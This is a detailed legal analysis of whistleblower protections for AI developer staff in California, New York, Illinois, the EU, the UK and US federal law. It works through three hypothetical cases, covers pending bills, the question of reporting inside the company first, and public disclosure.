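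Few engineers will know a model's total training compute, because the statute counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run, and different teams may do each part. Section 1102.5 helps by protecting employees who reasonably believed the law applied, even if they were mistaken. The legislature expected the compute threshold to become outdated. It acknowledged in its findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might come to pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

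### New York and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower law, Section 740 of its Labor Law, suits Case C much better. It protects an employee who reasonably believes that an employer's activity, policy or practice breaks a law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger doesn't have to involve a minimum number of casualties or a listed weapon or crime. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a danger of significant harm to even one person can be enough.

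Section 740 also covers former employees and individual contractors. A protected report can go to a supervisor or a public body, which includes legislatures, courts, regulators and law enforcement agencies. Before going to a public body, the employee must usually try in good faith to notify the employer. The danger has to concern health or safety, so a prediction that an AI agent would steal another company's data might not qualify unless the theft also broke a law.

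New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI law similar to California's SB 53, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Kodama and Chen report that it requires more detailed frameworks than SB 53 and gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report safety incidents. More detailed frameworks should contain more promises specific enough that a breach could be reported. Section 740 protects reports of state law violations, so it will cover reports of RAISE Act violations.

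Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has protected employees who disclose, in good faith, a practice they believe breaks state or federal law or poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Protected disclosures include those made to government and law enforcement agencies, supervisors and company officers. If the state's AI legislation makes a developer's safety commitments binding, the Act will protect employees who report breaches of them.

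None of this helps the engineer in the three cases, who works in California. A colleague on the same project who works in the company's New York office could have quite different rights.

### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects a wider group of people than any of the American laws above. It covers employees, self-employed workers, shareholders, managers, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and the staff of contractors and suppliers. It also protects people who help a whistleblower, and colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. The Institute for Law & AI considers protecting relatives useful for AI, because in the San Francisco Bay Area both members of a couple often work in the industry.

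The Directive covers a narrower range of subjects. It applies to breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety, consumer protection and data protection, but not to danger that involves no such breach. A breach can include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without clearly violating its wording. The whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach that the Directive covers. They can report to their employer or to a competent authority. The Directive also protects public disclosure in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time.

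Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends the Directive to infringements of the Act. The legislation set August 2, 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk systems. In January 2026, Kodama and Chen expected employees with contracts under EU law to have enforceable protection from August. The Directive works through national legislation, so procedures and remedies differ between member states.

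The AI Act covers more models than SB 53. Its safety obligations for the most capable general-purpose models normally start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. They probably apply to many Claude models that are too small to meet the California threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, conduct and document adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks.

An engineer employed in the EU would therefore have a strong claim to protection in Case A. Case B might also qualify if the company adopted its red-teaming rule to meet the Act's adversarial testing requirement and the breach left that requirement unmet. Even Case C is arguable, since releasing a seriously dangerous model could mean that the developer failed to mitigate a systemic risk. The engineer would need to explain why the company's precautions fell short of the law.

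The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further on Case C. Companies that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities work-related information about systemic risks from their models, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe it. The information need not reveal a breach, and the promise is not limited to staff in Europe. But the code is voluntary, and an engineer in California would struggle to enforce the promise in court. The European AI Office, which supervises these developers, could take a breach of the promise into account, and it runs an online tool that whistleblowers can use to contact it.

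### The United Kingdom

British law matters particularly to the staff of Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker's disclosure can qualify for protection if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of the matters listed in the Act. These include a crime, a failure to comply with a legal obligation, a danger to anyone's health or safety, damage to the environment, and deliberate concealment of any of these. The disclosure can concern something that has happened, is happening or is likely to happen.

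"Worker" is broader than "employee" and includes agency staff and some contractors, but not people genuinely in business for themselves. The health and safety category fits Case C well because the danger need not be catastrophic or unlawful. In Case A, the false report could count as deliberate concealment of a danger, even if no British statute required the test.

Tribunals have accepted that breaching an employment contract can count as breaching a legal obligation, so this category can cover some company policies. If staff contracts make the red-teaming rule binding, the engineer in Case B could argue that breaking it qualifies. The engineer would also need a reasonable belief that reporting the breach served the public interest, which would be easier to show for a model used by millions than for a prototype never used outside the company.

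The law protects disclosures to the employer most readily, followed by disclosures to a "prescribed person" on an official list. The list follows the responsibilities of existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner for data protection, and none of them is an obvious recipient for a concern that a model could help somebody make a weapon. An engineer with that concern could take it to a Member of Parliament, since MPs are also on the list. Disclosures to journalists or others can qualify for protection, but under much stricter conditions.

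### What US federal law covers now

No federal statute specifically protects AI whistleblowers in private companies, but some general laws can apply. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, certain other frauds or violations of SEC rules to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a superior. It has covered Anthropic's staff since the company listed in November 2026. An employee could have reasonable grounds to report fraud if a company falsely tells the public that it ran a dangerous-capability test and the claim would matter to investors. Many false statements about safety would not matter enough to investors to meet that standard.

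People who work for government contractors may have broader protection. A law in the defence bill for fiscal 2013 protects employees of federal contractors and subcontractors who report violations of law related to a federal contract or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A similar law covers defence contractors. Recipients include members of Congress, inspectors general and the Justice Department. The words on danger don't mention a contract, though a court might still expect some connection to the government's work. An engineer in Case C at a developer that sells to the government has reason to ask a lawyer whether this protection applies. These laws weaken the claim, common in the debate over new legislation, that federal law gives private-sector staff almost no protection when they warn of AI dangers.

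### The bills in Congress

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 by Republican Chuck Grassley with senators from both parties, would protect whistleblowers whether or not their employer is a listed company or a government contractor. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors paid by any business, not just by large AI developers. It would protect reports to a superior, a colleague with authority to act, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress, but not public disclosure.

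It covers three subjects:

- violations of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI;
- failures to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

An employee who won would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. If the Department of Labor did not decide the complaint within 180 days, the employee could normally take the case to federal court and ask for a jury.

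The main dispute is over the words about an appropriate response. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, argues that this wording forces the whistleblower to prove both that a danger exists and that the employer dealt with it badly. Employers could then point to almost any response, however superficial. This is a real problem in Case C, because a large developer will usually have held meetings and written memos about the risk. But the objection is slightly overstated, because the bill protects reports about conduct that the person reasonably believes to be a violation. The engineer would need good reasons to think the response was inadequate, but not proof.

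The bill's first subject is limited to violations of federal law, so it would not cover the breach in Case A, where the framework is required by a Californian law, SB 53. The engineer would have to argue that skipping the test left a serious danger unaddressed, or that the false report broke a federal rule, such as the ban on deceptive business practices. Gitau and colleagues propose adding state AI laws and including researchers at independent evaluation organisations, who may see suppressed or distorted test results but work for neither the developer nor one of its contractors in the ordinary sense.

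PolicySoup's legislative tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), lists the bill as still in the Senate committee that handles labour matters. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons sought faster passage by offering nearly identical protections as Senate amendment 6115 to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment's coverage of contractors as an improvement, although the original bill already covered them. According to the Congressional Record (2026) for June 24, the amendment was to "lie on the table", which means that senators had not adopted it but could call it up later.

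It is unconfirmed whether the protections survived the negotiations between the two chambers. On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise text based on the bill it had approved on June 16 and the one the House passed on July 22. Grassley and Coons filed their amendment after June 16, so the compromise could include it only if the House had approved something similar or the negotiators added it. Neither the committee's announcement nor the titles of the nine divisions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) mention AI whistleblowers, though the last division, "Other Matters", could contain a provision on almost any subject. Even if the compromise includes the protections, employees can't rely on them until the bill becomes law.

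The draft Great American AI Act, a broader proposal, also contains whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues rate it below Grassley's bill, though they find that both protect internal and outside reports based on a reasonable belief. The draft's effect on state laws has attracted more attention than its whistleblower protections.

### The dispute over state laws

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) names Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as the draft's sponsors. Preemption means federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Supporters argue that companies need one national standard instead of up to fifty. Opponents reply that Congress has not yet produced one, and that preemption would remove existing rules.

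In July 2025, the Senate blocked an attempt to preempt state AI laws. MeriTalk reported that negotiators later left preemption out of the defence bill for fiscal 2026, despite President Trump's support for it. Trump then tried to discourage state laws by executive order, but six months later ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase these laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) forecasts that the November 2026 midterm elections will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

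Preemption could weaken protection for whistleblowers without mentioning them. If Congress suspended SB 53's requirement to follow a published framework but left California's Labor Code alone, Section 1102.5 would still protect reports of lawbreaking. But skipping the promised test in Case A would no longer break the law. Grassley's bill would not fill the gap by itself, because it covers violations of federal law. Protection would depend largely on whether Congress created a similar federal duty and protected employees who reported breaches of it.

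### The three cases compared

The table assumes that the engineer is an employee covered by each law, has reasonable grounds for the belief, and reports to an authority the law recognises. It also assumes that the developer and the model in Case A meet SB 53's thresholds, and that the promise to run the test is in the framework the law requires.

| Law | Case A: skipped test and false report | Case B: broken internal rule only | Case C: danger but no broken rule |
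|---|---|---|---|
| California, Section 1102.5 | Yes. SB 53 makes both the omission and the false statement violations of law. | No. A company rule is not a law. | No. There is no violation to report. |
| California, SB 53 | Yes. It covers breaches of its own transparency rules. | No, unless the breach creates a catastrophic risk. | Only if the danger meets the definition of catastrophic risk. |
| New York and Illinois | Probably, if the false report broke a law or the missing test creates a danger. The RAISE Act strengthens the case in New York from 2027. | No, unless the breach creates a substantial and specific danger. | Yes, if the danger to health or safety is substantial and specific. |
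| EU Directive and AI Act | Yes. The Act requires evaluation of the most capable models. | Only if the breach also left the Act's testing duty unmet. | Arguable, if the company failed to mitigate a systemic risk. |
| United Kingdom | Probably, as concealment of a danger or breach of a legal obligation. | Doubtful. It depends on the contract and the public interest. | Yes, if the model endangers anyone's health or safety. |
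| Existing US federal law | Possibly, at a listed company that misled investors. | No. | Possibly, at a federal contractor. |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not law) | Probably, through an unaddressed danger or a breach of federal law. | No, unless the breach leaves a serious danger unaddressed. | Yes, if the company's response seems inadequate on reasonable grounds. |

Case B leaves the engineer least protected, although it is the kind of breach that a company's own rules most plainly ask staff to report. In California, even the internal report is unprotected, because Section 1102.5 covers a complaint to a manager only if it concerns a suspected violation of law. An engineer who reports the broken red-teaming rule to the compliance team, as the policy asks, and then loses the job would have to rely mainly on the company's promise not to retaliate.

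## Whether an employee must report inside the company first

An employee can lose legal protection for an outside report by making it before reporting inside the company. In California, an engineer who reports the skipped test in Case A directly to the Attorney General has the same protection as one who told the compliance team first, but in New York that engineer might have no protection. In Ohio, an employee who reports a felony to the police before telling a manager has no protection under the state's whistleblower statute.

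### A duty, a condition and a reward

An employee who ignores a company's internal reporting duty risks discipline, but company policy cannot reduce the protection that a statute gives. Some statutes themselves require employees to report internally first. They do not penalize an employee who skips this step and goes straight to an authority, but that employee has no claim under the statute if the employer retaliates. Other laws only reward internal reports, usually with money, and protect an outside report whether or not the employee also reported internally.

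Staff can easily confuse a company's reporting rules with the legal conditions for protection, because companies seldom explain the difference in their policies. An engineer in California who reads that suspected breaches go to Compliance may wrongly conclude that a report to a regulator is unprotected until Compliance has been told. An employee in New York could make the opposite mistake at OpenAI, which tells staff that they can go to an authority without telling the company. OpenAI's promise to tolerate such reports does not remove the notice requirement in New York's statute, so an employee who relied on it might have to sue on the promise instead.

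### Laws that require notice to the employer

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects a report to a public body only on two conditions. The employee must have made a good-faith effort to bring the problem to a supervisor's attention, and must have given the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct it. The notice can be oral, and the section does not define how long a reasonable opportunity lasts. The employee can skip this step if:

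- there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety;
- the employee reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment;
- the practice could reasonably be expected to endanger the welfare of a minor;
- the employee reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to physical harm to anyone;
- the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not correct the problem.

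These exceptions would help in many AI cases. In Case A, the company falsely told the public that it had run a test, so an engineer could reasonably fear that managers would also alter the logs. Someone who finds that a chatbot is having sexual conversations with children does not have to tell the company first. Case C is harder because an unreleased model may be dangerous without the danger being imminent, and a supervisor who knows about the risk may sincerely intend to deal with it before release. An engineer in the New York office with that worry should tell a supervisor first, preferably by email, so that there is a record.

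The notice requirement also applies only when the employee takes the matter to the authority. An employee does not have to tell the employer before giving information to a public body already investigating the practice, or before refusing to take part in the practice.

New Jersey is stricter about the form of the report. *Written notice required* (2023), in the New Jersey Revised Statutes, requires the employee to notify a supervisor in writing and allow a reasonable opportunity to correct the violation. The law excuses an employee who is reasonably certain that a supervisor already knows, or who reasonably fears physical harm in an emergency. It has no exception for evidence that might disappear. An engineer who expected managers to delete the test logs would still have to warn them in writing, unless the engineer was reasonably certain that one of them already knew nobody had run the test.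 In Case A, a manager may well have known, since somebody decided to skip the test, but an engineer several levels down may not know who made that decision.

Ohio has the most exacting procedure of the three states. Its statute, the Ohio Revised Code's *Reporting violations by state and local officials and employees* (2026), also applies to private employers, despite its title. The employee must tell a supervisor or other responsible officer orally and then file a written report that describes the violation in sufficient detail. The employer has 24 hours from the oral or written report, whichever came first, to correct the violation or make a reasonable and good-faith effort to do so. The employee may write to a prosecutor, the police or the relevant regulator only if the employer does neither.

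The employee has to wait only one day, but loses the outside route if the employer makes a good-faith effort to correct the problem in that time. A large AI company could start some kind of corrective work that quickly. The statute also requires the employer to tell the employee in writing, normally by the end of the next business day, what it has done or that it found no violation. That answer could be valuable evidence for the employee later.

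Ohio's whistleblower statute would cover few AI policy breaches. The violation must usually be a felony, or a crime that threatens someone with imminent injury or endangers the public. SB 53 imposes civil penalties on developers, so breaking it is not in itself a crime. Unusually for a whistleblower law, Ohio's statute also covers breaches of "company policy", but only if the employee reasonably believes they are also crimes of this kind and reports them to the employer. Employees may report criminal violations of certain environmental laws to the regulator without telling the employer first, and a legislature could write a similar exception for dangerous AI models.

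Ohio's courts enforce this sequence strictly. In *Contreras v. Ferro Corp* (1995), an employee learned of an illegal diversion of inventory at a company plant. While checking the allegations, he told a lawyer at General Electric, the local police and the district attorney before he told his own superiors. The Ohio Supreme Court rejected his claim because he had not strictly complied with the statute. Justice Pfeifer dissented, arguing that rules meant to protect the company make less sense when employees have acted against its wishes, as they have in many AI policy breaches, perhaps including Case B. But a company also has good reason to act on an internal report that someone has broken its rules, so his argument does not clearly favour reporting outside.

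Court News Ohio's *Village Employee Not Entitled to Whistleblower Protection* describes a later case that should worry technical staff more. Donald Lee oversaw a village's wastewater plant and played a major part in exposing a manufacturer's illegal chemical dumping. The village fired him in 2009. He sued, and the Ohio Supreme Court ruled against him 5–2 in 2014. Lee said he had given his supervisor a report in 2009, but by then he had been talking to environmental officials for years. The report also described equipment failures and needed repairs, and did not identify a crime by his employer. An engineer could make the same mistake by writing that "the evaluation run did not complete" when the concern is that the company broke its published framework.

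### Laws that leave the order to the employee

The California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) does not rank the recipients it lists for employees' reports. The state's workplace notice, reproduced in CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, does not rank them either and encourages employees to notify any of them.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* follows the same pattern. A large frontier developer must provide an anonymous internal channel, but a covered employee "may" use it and keeps the right to go to the Attorney General without using it first. The engineer in Case A could report to the company and the Attorney General on the same day. Senator Grassley's federal bill would also protect internal and outside reports without setting an order, and Luskin notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that it offers no cash awards that might favour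 one over the other.

The EU lets employees choose whether to report internally first, but the European Commission's 2018 proposal for the Whistleblower Directive would generally have required them to do so. A Council of the European Union paper from the negotiations lists the "tiered use" of reporting channels among the issues that governments discussed. In a later compromise, the Council (2019) agreed to encourage internal reporting instead of requiring it, on the ground that it helps to resolve risks to the public early and effectively.

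Article 10 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) lets people report to an authority either directly or after reporting internally. Article 7 requires member states to encourage internal reports first, but only where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation. This duty falls on governments, and an employee who goes directly to an authority loses no protection. The same protection applies to reports to EU bodies, so an engineer could go directly to the European AI Office about a breach of the AI Act.

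The Directive also improves internal channels, which may attract more reports to them than requiring staff to use them first would. Companies with 50 or more workers must have a channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. They must also give staff clear information on how to report to an authority. A European company's policy that told staff to contact Compliance but didn't mention the regulator would not meet this last requirement.

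### Paying people who tell the company first

Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC's whistleblower programme pays people who voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million. Awards range from 10% to 30% of the money collected.

When the SEC (2011) wrote the detailed rules, it received more than 240 comment letters and about 1,300 form letters, with opinion sharply divided on how the programme should treat companies' own compliance systems. The SEC chose to reward internal reporting rather than require it. It can increase a whistleblower's award for taking part in the company's compliance system and reduce it for interfering with that system. If the company investigates and passes its findings to the SEC, the whistleblower gets credit for everything the company found, including facts the whistleblower never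 knew. To qualify, the whistleblower must also send the original information to the SEC.

If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the rules also treat the SEC report as made on the date of the internal report. This matters because an award depends on the information being original, and a colleague might reach the SEC first. The SEC had proposed 90 days and extended the period in response to comments.

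Suppose that the company in Case A has sold shares to the public and that its false report about the safety test misled investors. The engineer tells Compliance on March 1, 2027.

| Date | Event | Effect on the engineer's claim |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The engineer reports to Compliance. | The 120 days begin. |
| April 15 | A colleague reports the same facts to the SEC. | The colleague is ahead for the moment. |
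| June 20 (day 111) | The engineer reports to the SEC. | The report counts from March 1, ahead of the colleague's. |
| June 29 (day 120) | The period ends. | This is the last day on which the engineer can claim the earlier date. |
| July 5 (day 126) | The engineer reports only now. | The report counts from July 5, behind the colleague's. |

If the engineer misses the deadline, they can still report, and they can still receive an award if the information adds something new. But an internal investigation can easily take longer than four months, so the engineer should not wait for it to finish.

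The SEC's reward rules encourage employees to report to the company first, but doing so can leave them with less protection against retaliation. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers had complained only within the company. In the example, an engineer fired in May would have to rely on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects internal reports at listed companies but does not offer Dodd-Frank's double back pay. Employees can avoid this problem by reporting to the company and the SEC at the same time.

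Goodwin's *SEC Approves Final Whistleblower Rules Under Dodd-Frank* (2011) reports that Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, presented the rules as a balance because they "incentivize, but do not require" the use of compliance programmes. The National Law Review reported that Robert Khuzami, the SEC's enforcement director, said requiring internal reports first would sometimes force whistleblowers to report fraud to the insiders they suspected of it. The US nuclear regulator also encourages workers to tell their employer first but does not require it.

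Commissioner Kathleen Casey objected that the rules favoured "a pound of cure over an ounce of prevention" and overestimated the SEC's ability to sort through the tips that large payments would attract. MDMC's *Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Program*, a law firm's critique, argued that mandatory internal reporting would have let the SEC use its strained resources better and made companies' spending on compliance more worthwhile. Several companies, law firms and business groups asked the SEC to exempt employers from the retaliation rules when they punished someone for ignoring the company's internal reporting requirements. This would have made a company's policy nearly as binding as a law requiring employees to report internally first. The SEC did not adopt the exemption, and Rule 21F-17 separately forbids companies to impede contact with the SEC.

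The programme's main limit for AI staff is that it pays only for information about securities violations. It therefore offers nothing in Case B, and nothing in Case C unless the company misled investors about the danger.

### Going public

Most US whistleblower laws for the private sector, including California's, do not protect employees who disclose information to the press. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not protect two auditors who gave information to a Seattle newspaper.

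European law is less strict about reporting inside the company first. Under Article 15 of the Whistleblower Directive, people who go public keep their protection if they have already reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. Authorities normally have three months, or six in justified cases. People can also go public at once if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. They can also do so if a report to the authority would carry a risk of retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because the authority may be colluding with the wrongdoer.

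The phrase about irreversible damage could matter for AI, because a company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. An engineer in the EU who learned that a company was about to publish the weights of an untested and probably dangerous model would have a plausible case for going public immediately. The information must still concern a breach of EU law in one of the areas the Directive covers, so a general warning that the industry is moving too fast would not qualify.

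The European Court of Human Rights has developed a broader protection from the right to freedom of expression. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the head of the press department at Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office gave a newspaper letters that suggested political interference in a criminal case. The office dismissed him, and the court found that the dismissal violated his rights. It weighed six factors: whether he had another effective channel, the public interest in the information, its authenticity, the harm to the employer, his motives and the severity of the punishment. The court held that employees should normally go to a superior or an authority first, but it excused Guja because he had no effective alternative.

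*Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) bears more directly on Case C. Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PwC, gave a journalist documents, mostly tax returns, that showed the legal arrangements multinational companies used for their taxes in Luxembourg. A Luxembourg court fined him €1,000, and the European court's Grand Chamber ruled by twelve votes to five that this violated his freedom of expression. The Grand Chamber accepted that information can be in the public interest even if it reveals no illegality, and that internal complaints are unlikely to achieve much when the practice is lawful and part of the employer's ordinary business. An engineer who objects to a lawful release decision is in much the same position. But the ruling has no force in California, and even where it applies, the court balances interests after the fact, so nobody can be sure of winning in advance. Halet won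 more than ten years after the leak.

Campaigners in the United States have not settled on whether to seek protection for public disclosure. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a July 2026 guide for legislators from AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, Ganz and Koch (2026) advised against seeking it because it would be unprecedented in the US. That same month, Ganz and Koch joined Gitau and colleagues in proposing it for the federal bill. The group repeated that American law has no precedent for such protection, but argued that the law should reflect developers' description of AI as an unprecedented and high-risk technology. Perhaps Ganz and Koch thought it worth asking for more in a bill already before Congress than in a template for new ones.

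They also overstate the lack of precedent. The Whistleblower Protection Act, which they use elsewhere as a model, covers federal employees and can protect disclosures to the press. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government was cutting back on marshals for long flights, and the Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 2015. It would be more accurate to call such protection very unusual for private employees.

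The proposed amendment would protect a public disclosure on any one of three grounds:

- the person has reported internally or to an authority, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable period;
- the person reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health;
- the person reasonably believes that an official report would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

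The proposal is looser than Article 15. An engineer who had told only the company could go to the press without first trying a regulator. Fear of retaliation would also be enough, and most people who report their employer can reasonably claim it. The proposal excludes classified information but not other dangerous details, such as a method for getting a model to help with a pathogen. Congress would probably want to close that gap before seriously considering the idea.

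### The argument for internal-first rules

The first argument for reporting internally is speed. A company can stop a release or rerun a test the same afternoon, while a regulator may need weeks to work out what the report means. This advantage depends on the company wanting to fix the problem. In Case B, where somebody broke an internal rule and management may not know, it probably does. In Case A, the people who could rerun the test may be the ones who approved the false report, and early notice gives them time to prepare a defence. New York's exceptions address this, but the employee must judge the supervisor's intentions and then defend that judgement in court.

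Supporters also argue that outsiders lack context. OpenAI makes this point about safety concerns, and it is strongest in Case C, where the engineer may not know about safeguards that another team is building. Ganz and Koch implicitly concede some of this when they recommend that agencies receiving AI reports have ready access to technical experts, since their capacity to respond may otherwise be weak. Case A requires much less context, because an investigator doesn't need to understand the finer points of the model to establish whether the company ran a test it claimed to have run. A regulator can also ask the company for its side.

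Secrecy is a more serious concern in AI than in most industries. A report might describe how to bypass a model's safeguards or where a company stores its weights, and Transformer reported that executives feared losing trade secrets. But these are mainly reasons not to publish the information. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, and the Attorney General must strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety before passing them to other parts of government. The EU's authorities must keep their reporting channels confidential. An authority could still be hacked or leak the information, and its security may well be worse than a leading AI company's. An employee can reduce that risk by describing the problem first and leaving out the technical details until the authority has a safe way to receive them.

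Businesses worry most that employees will bypass internal channels if they can report outside the company. McDermott's *SEC Whistleblower Rules Encourage but Do Not Require Internal Reporting* describes this as a widespread worry among those who commented on the SEC's proposal, given the size of the possible rewards. If they were right, companies would lose the chance to correct small mistakes, such as an evaluation finished three days late, and regulators would receive too many minor reports to handle. But Karl Koch of AIWI told Transformer that companies improve their internal channels when countries pass whistleblower protections, so their leaders hear about problems earlier. A company does have a reason to treat its staff well if it knows they can go to the regulator, but Koch is not a neutral source, because he campaigns for such laws.

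Even if all these points were correct, they would show only that employees should usually tell the company first. An internal-first statute goes further by letting the employer punish those who do not. That could be worthwhile if the threat changed what employees did, but it can only affect those who know about it. Many of the AI company insiders whom AIWI interviewed did not understand their own employer's reporting system, and they are unlikely to know the notice provisions of state labour law. The rule would not change what employees unaware of it did, but it could still defeat their claims in court. Encouragement, money and a decent internal channel serve the same goal without penalising people who did not know the rule.

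### What employees do when they can choose

The SEC's programme offers a partial test, because it has let employees bypass their companies since 2011 and pays some of them large awards. Even so, in its 2021 report, about three-quarters of the award recipients who worked for the company in question had either reported internally first or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew. The rules also reward recipients for having reported internally, which may raise the figure. Still, if large payments had led most insiders to skip the company, the figure should have been much lower.

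In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), the legal scholars Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel used survey experiments with more than 2,000 US employees to study what makes people report illegal conduct at work. Participants read about such conduct under different legal regimes, which variously offered protection from retaliation, imposed a duty to report, threatened a fine for silence, or paid a reward. They then estimated how likely they and others would be to report it. The best incentive depended on how wrong the conduct seemed. When participants found it morally outrageous, a duty could be effective, and a reward could be unnecessary or even discourage reports. Money mattered more when the conduct did not outrage them.

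This suggests that a company's reporting duty will work better for a faked safety test than for missing paperwork, which most people would report only if they lost nothing by doing so. But participants were predicting their behaviour in an imaginary situation, with no career at stake. They also considered illegal conduct, whereas no law is broken in Case B or Case C, so outrage at lawbreaking would not motivate an engineer to report. The sums involved are different too. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. A modest reward would not make up for losing that, and a modest fine for silence would have little effect.

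Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied real decisions in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*. The False Claims Act lets private individuals sue companies that have defrauded the US government and keep part of the money. Court rulings had changed the financial incentives in only some parts of the country, which created something close to a natural experiment. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits. The government also investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the cases, and more cases ended in settlements, so the additional claims do not seem to have been frivolous. According to a figure Luskin cites, whistleblower tips accounted for about 70% of the civil fraud money that the US recovered from 1987 to 2023, or nearly $53 billion.

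These results weaken the objection that rewards mostly attract bad tips. They apply only partly to AI, because fraud against the government leaves invoices that a court can check and money that can be recovered and shared with the whistleblower. A skipped safety test may cause no measurable loss, and in Case C there may be nothing to recover unless the disaster happens.

The best evidence for the value of internal channels is Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's 2020 study of nearly two million internal reports at listed US firms. The data came from NAVEX, whose software Anthropic has used for anonymous reports. In a summary for *Harvard Business Review*, Stubben and Welch wrote that a one-standard-deviation increase in internal reports was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in total settlements over three years. An AI company should therefore not find a low number of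 internal reports reassuring. But most of the reports in the study concern ordinary workplace matters, such as treatment by managers, and lawsuits are a poor measure of dangers that have not yet caused harm. The study also does not test whether a legal requirement to report internally would produce more reports or better outcomes.

Figures on who detects fraud often appear in this debate and are easy to misread. Ganz and Koch, citing a 2018 law review article, write that whistleblower protections surface 40% of fraud in other industries, against 16.5% for internal audits. Those numbers closely match the 2016 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which asked its members how investigated frauds had first come to light. In the 2024 edition, based on 1,921 cases, tips accounted for 43% and internal audits for 14%. Only about half of those tips came from employees. The rest came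 mostly from customers, suppliers and other outsiders, and many tips from both groups went to the company itself. The survey supports the idea that people notice things auditors miss, but it does not measure the effect of legal protection or give a reason to prefer outside reports to internal ones. An AI company's customers would also be much less likely to notice a skipped test than a false invoice.

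There is little direct evidence from AI companies. AIWI's interviews give no numbers, and Transformer's account of sources who first tried official channels comes from a journalist, who meets only the people for whom those channels failed.

Better figures may come from California. From January 1, 2027, SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish anonymised information each year about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The statute does not require the Attorney General to state how many of those employees had told their company first, but the office could ask them and include the answer. Large developers already have to share internal reports with their directors every quarter, so they could publish the number of these reports with little extra work.

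## When an internal reporting rule unlawfully blocks outside reports

An employer may usually require staff to report a breach internally, even if they also report it to an authority. The requirement becomes unlawful if staff must tell the company or get its approval before they contact an authority. It is also unlawful if staff who have told the company may not tell anyone else, or if the company lets staff report outside the company but then punishes those who do for breaking another rule, such as a deadline for telling Compliance.

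This test summarises several overlapping laws and is not set out in any single statute. The law with the longest enforcement record comes from securities regulation.

### SEC Rule 21F-17

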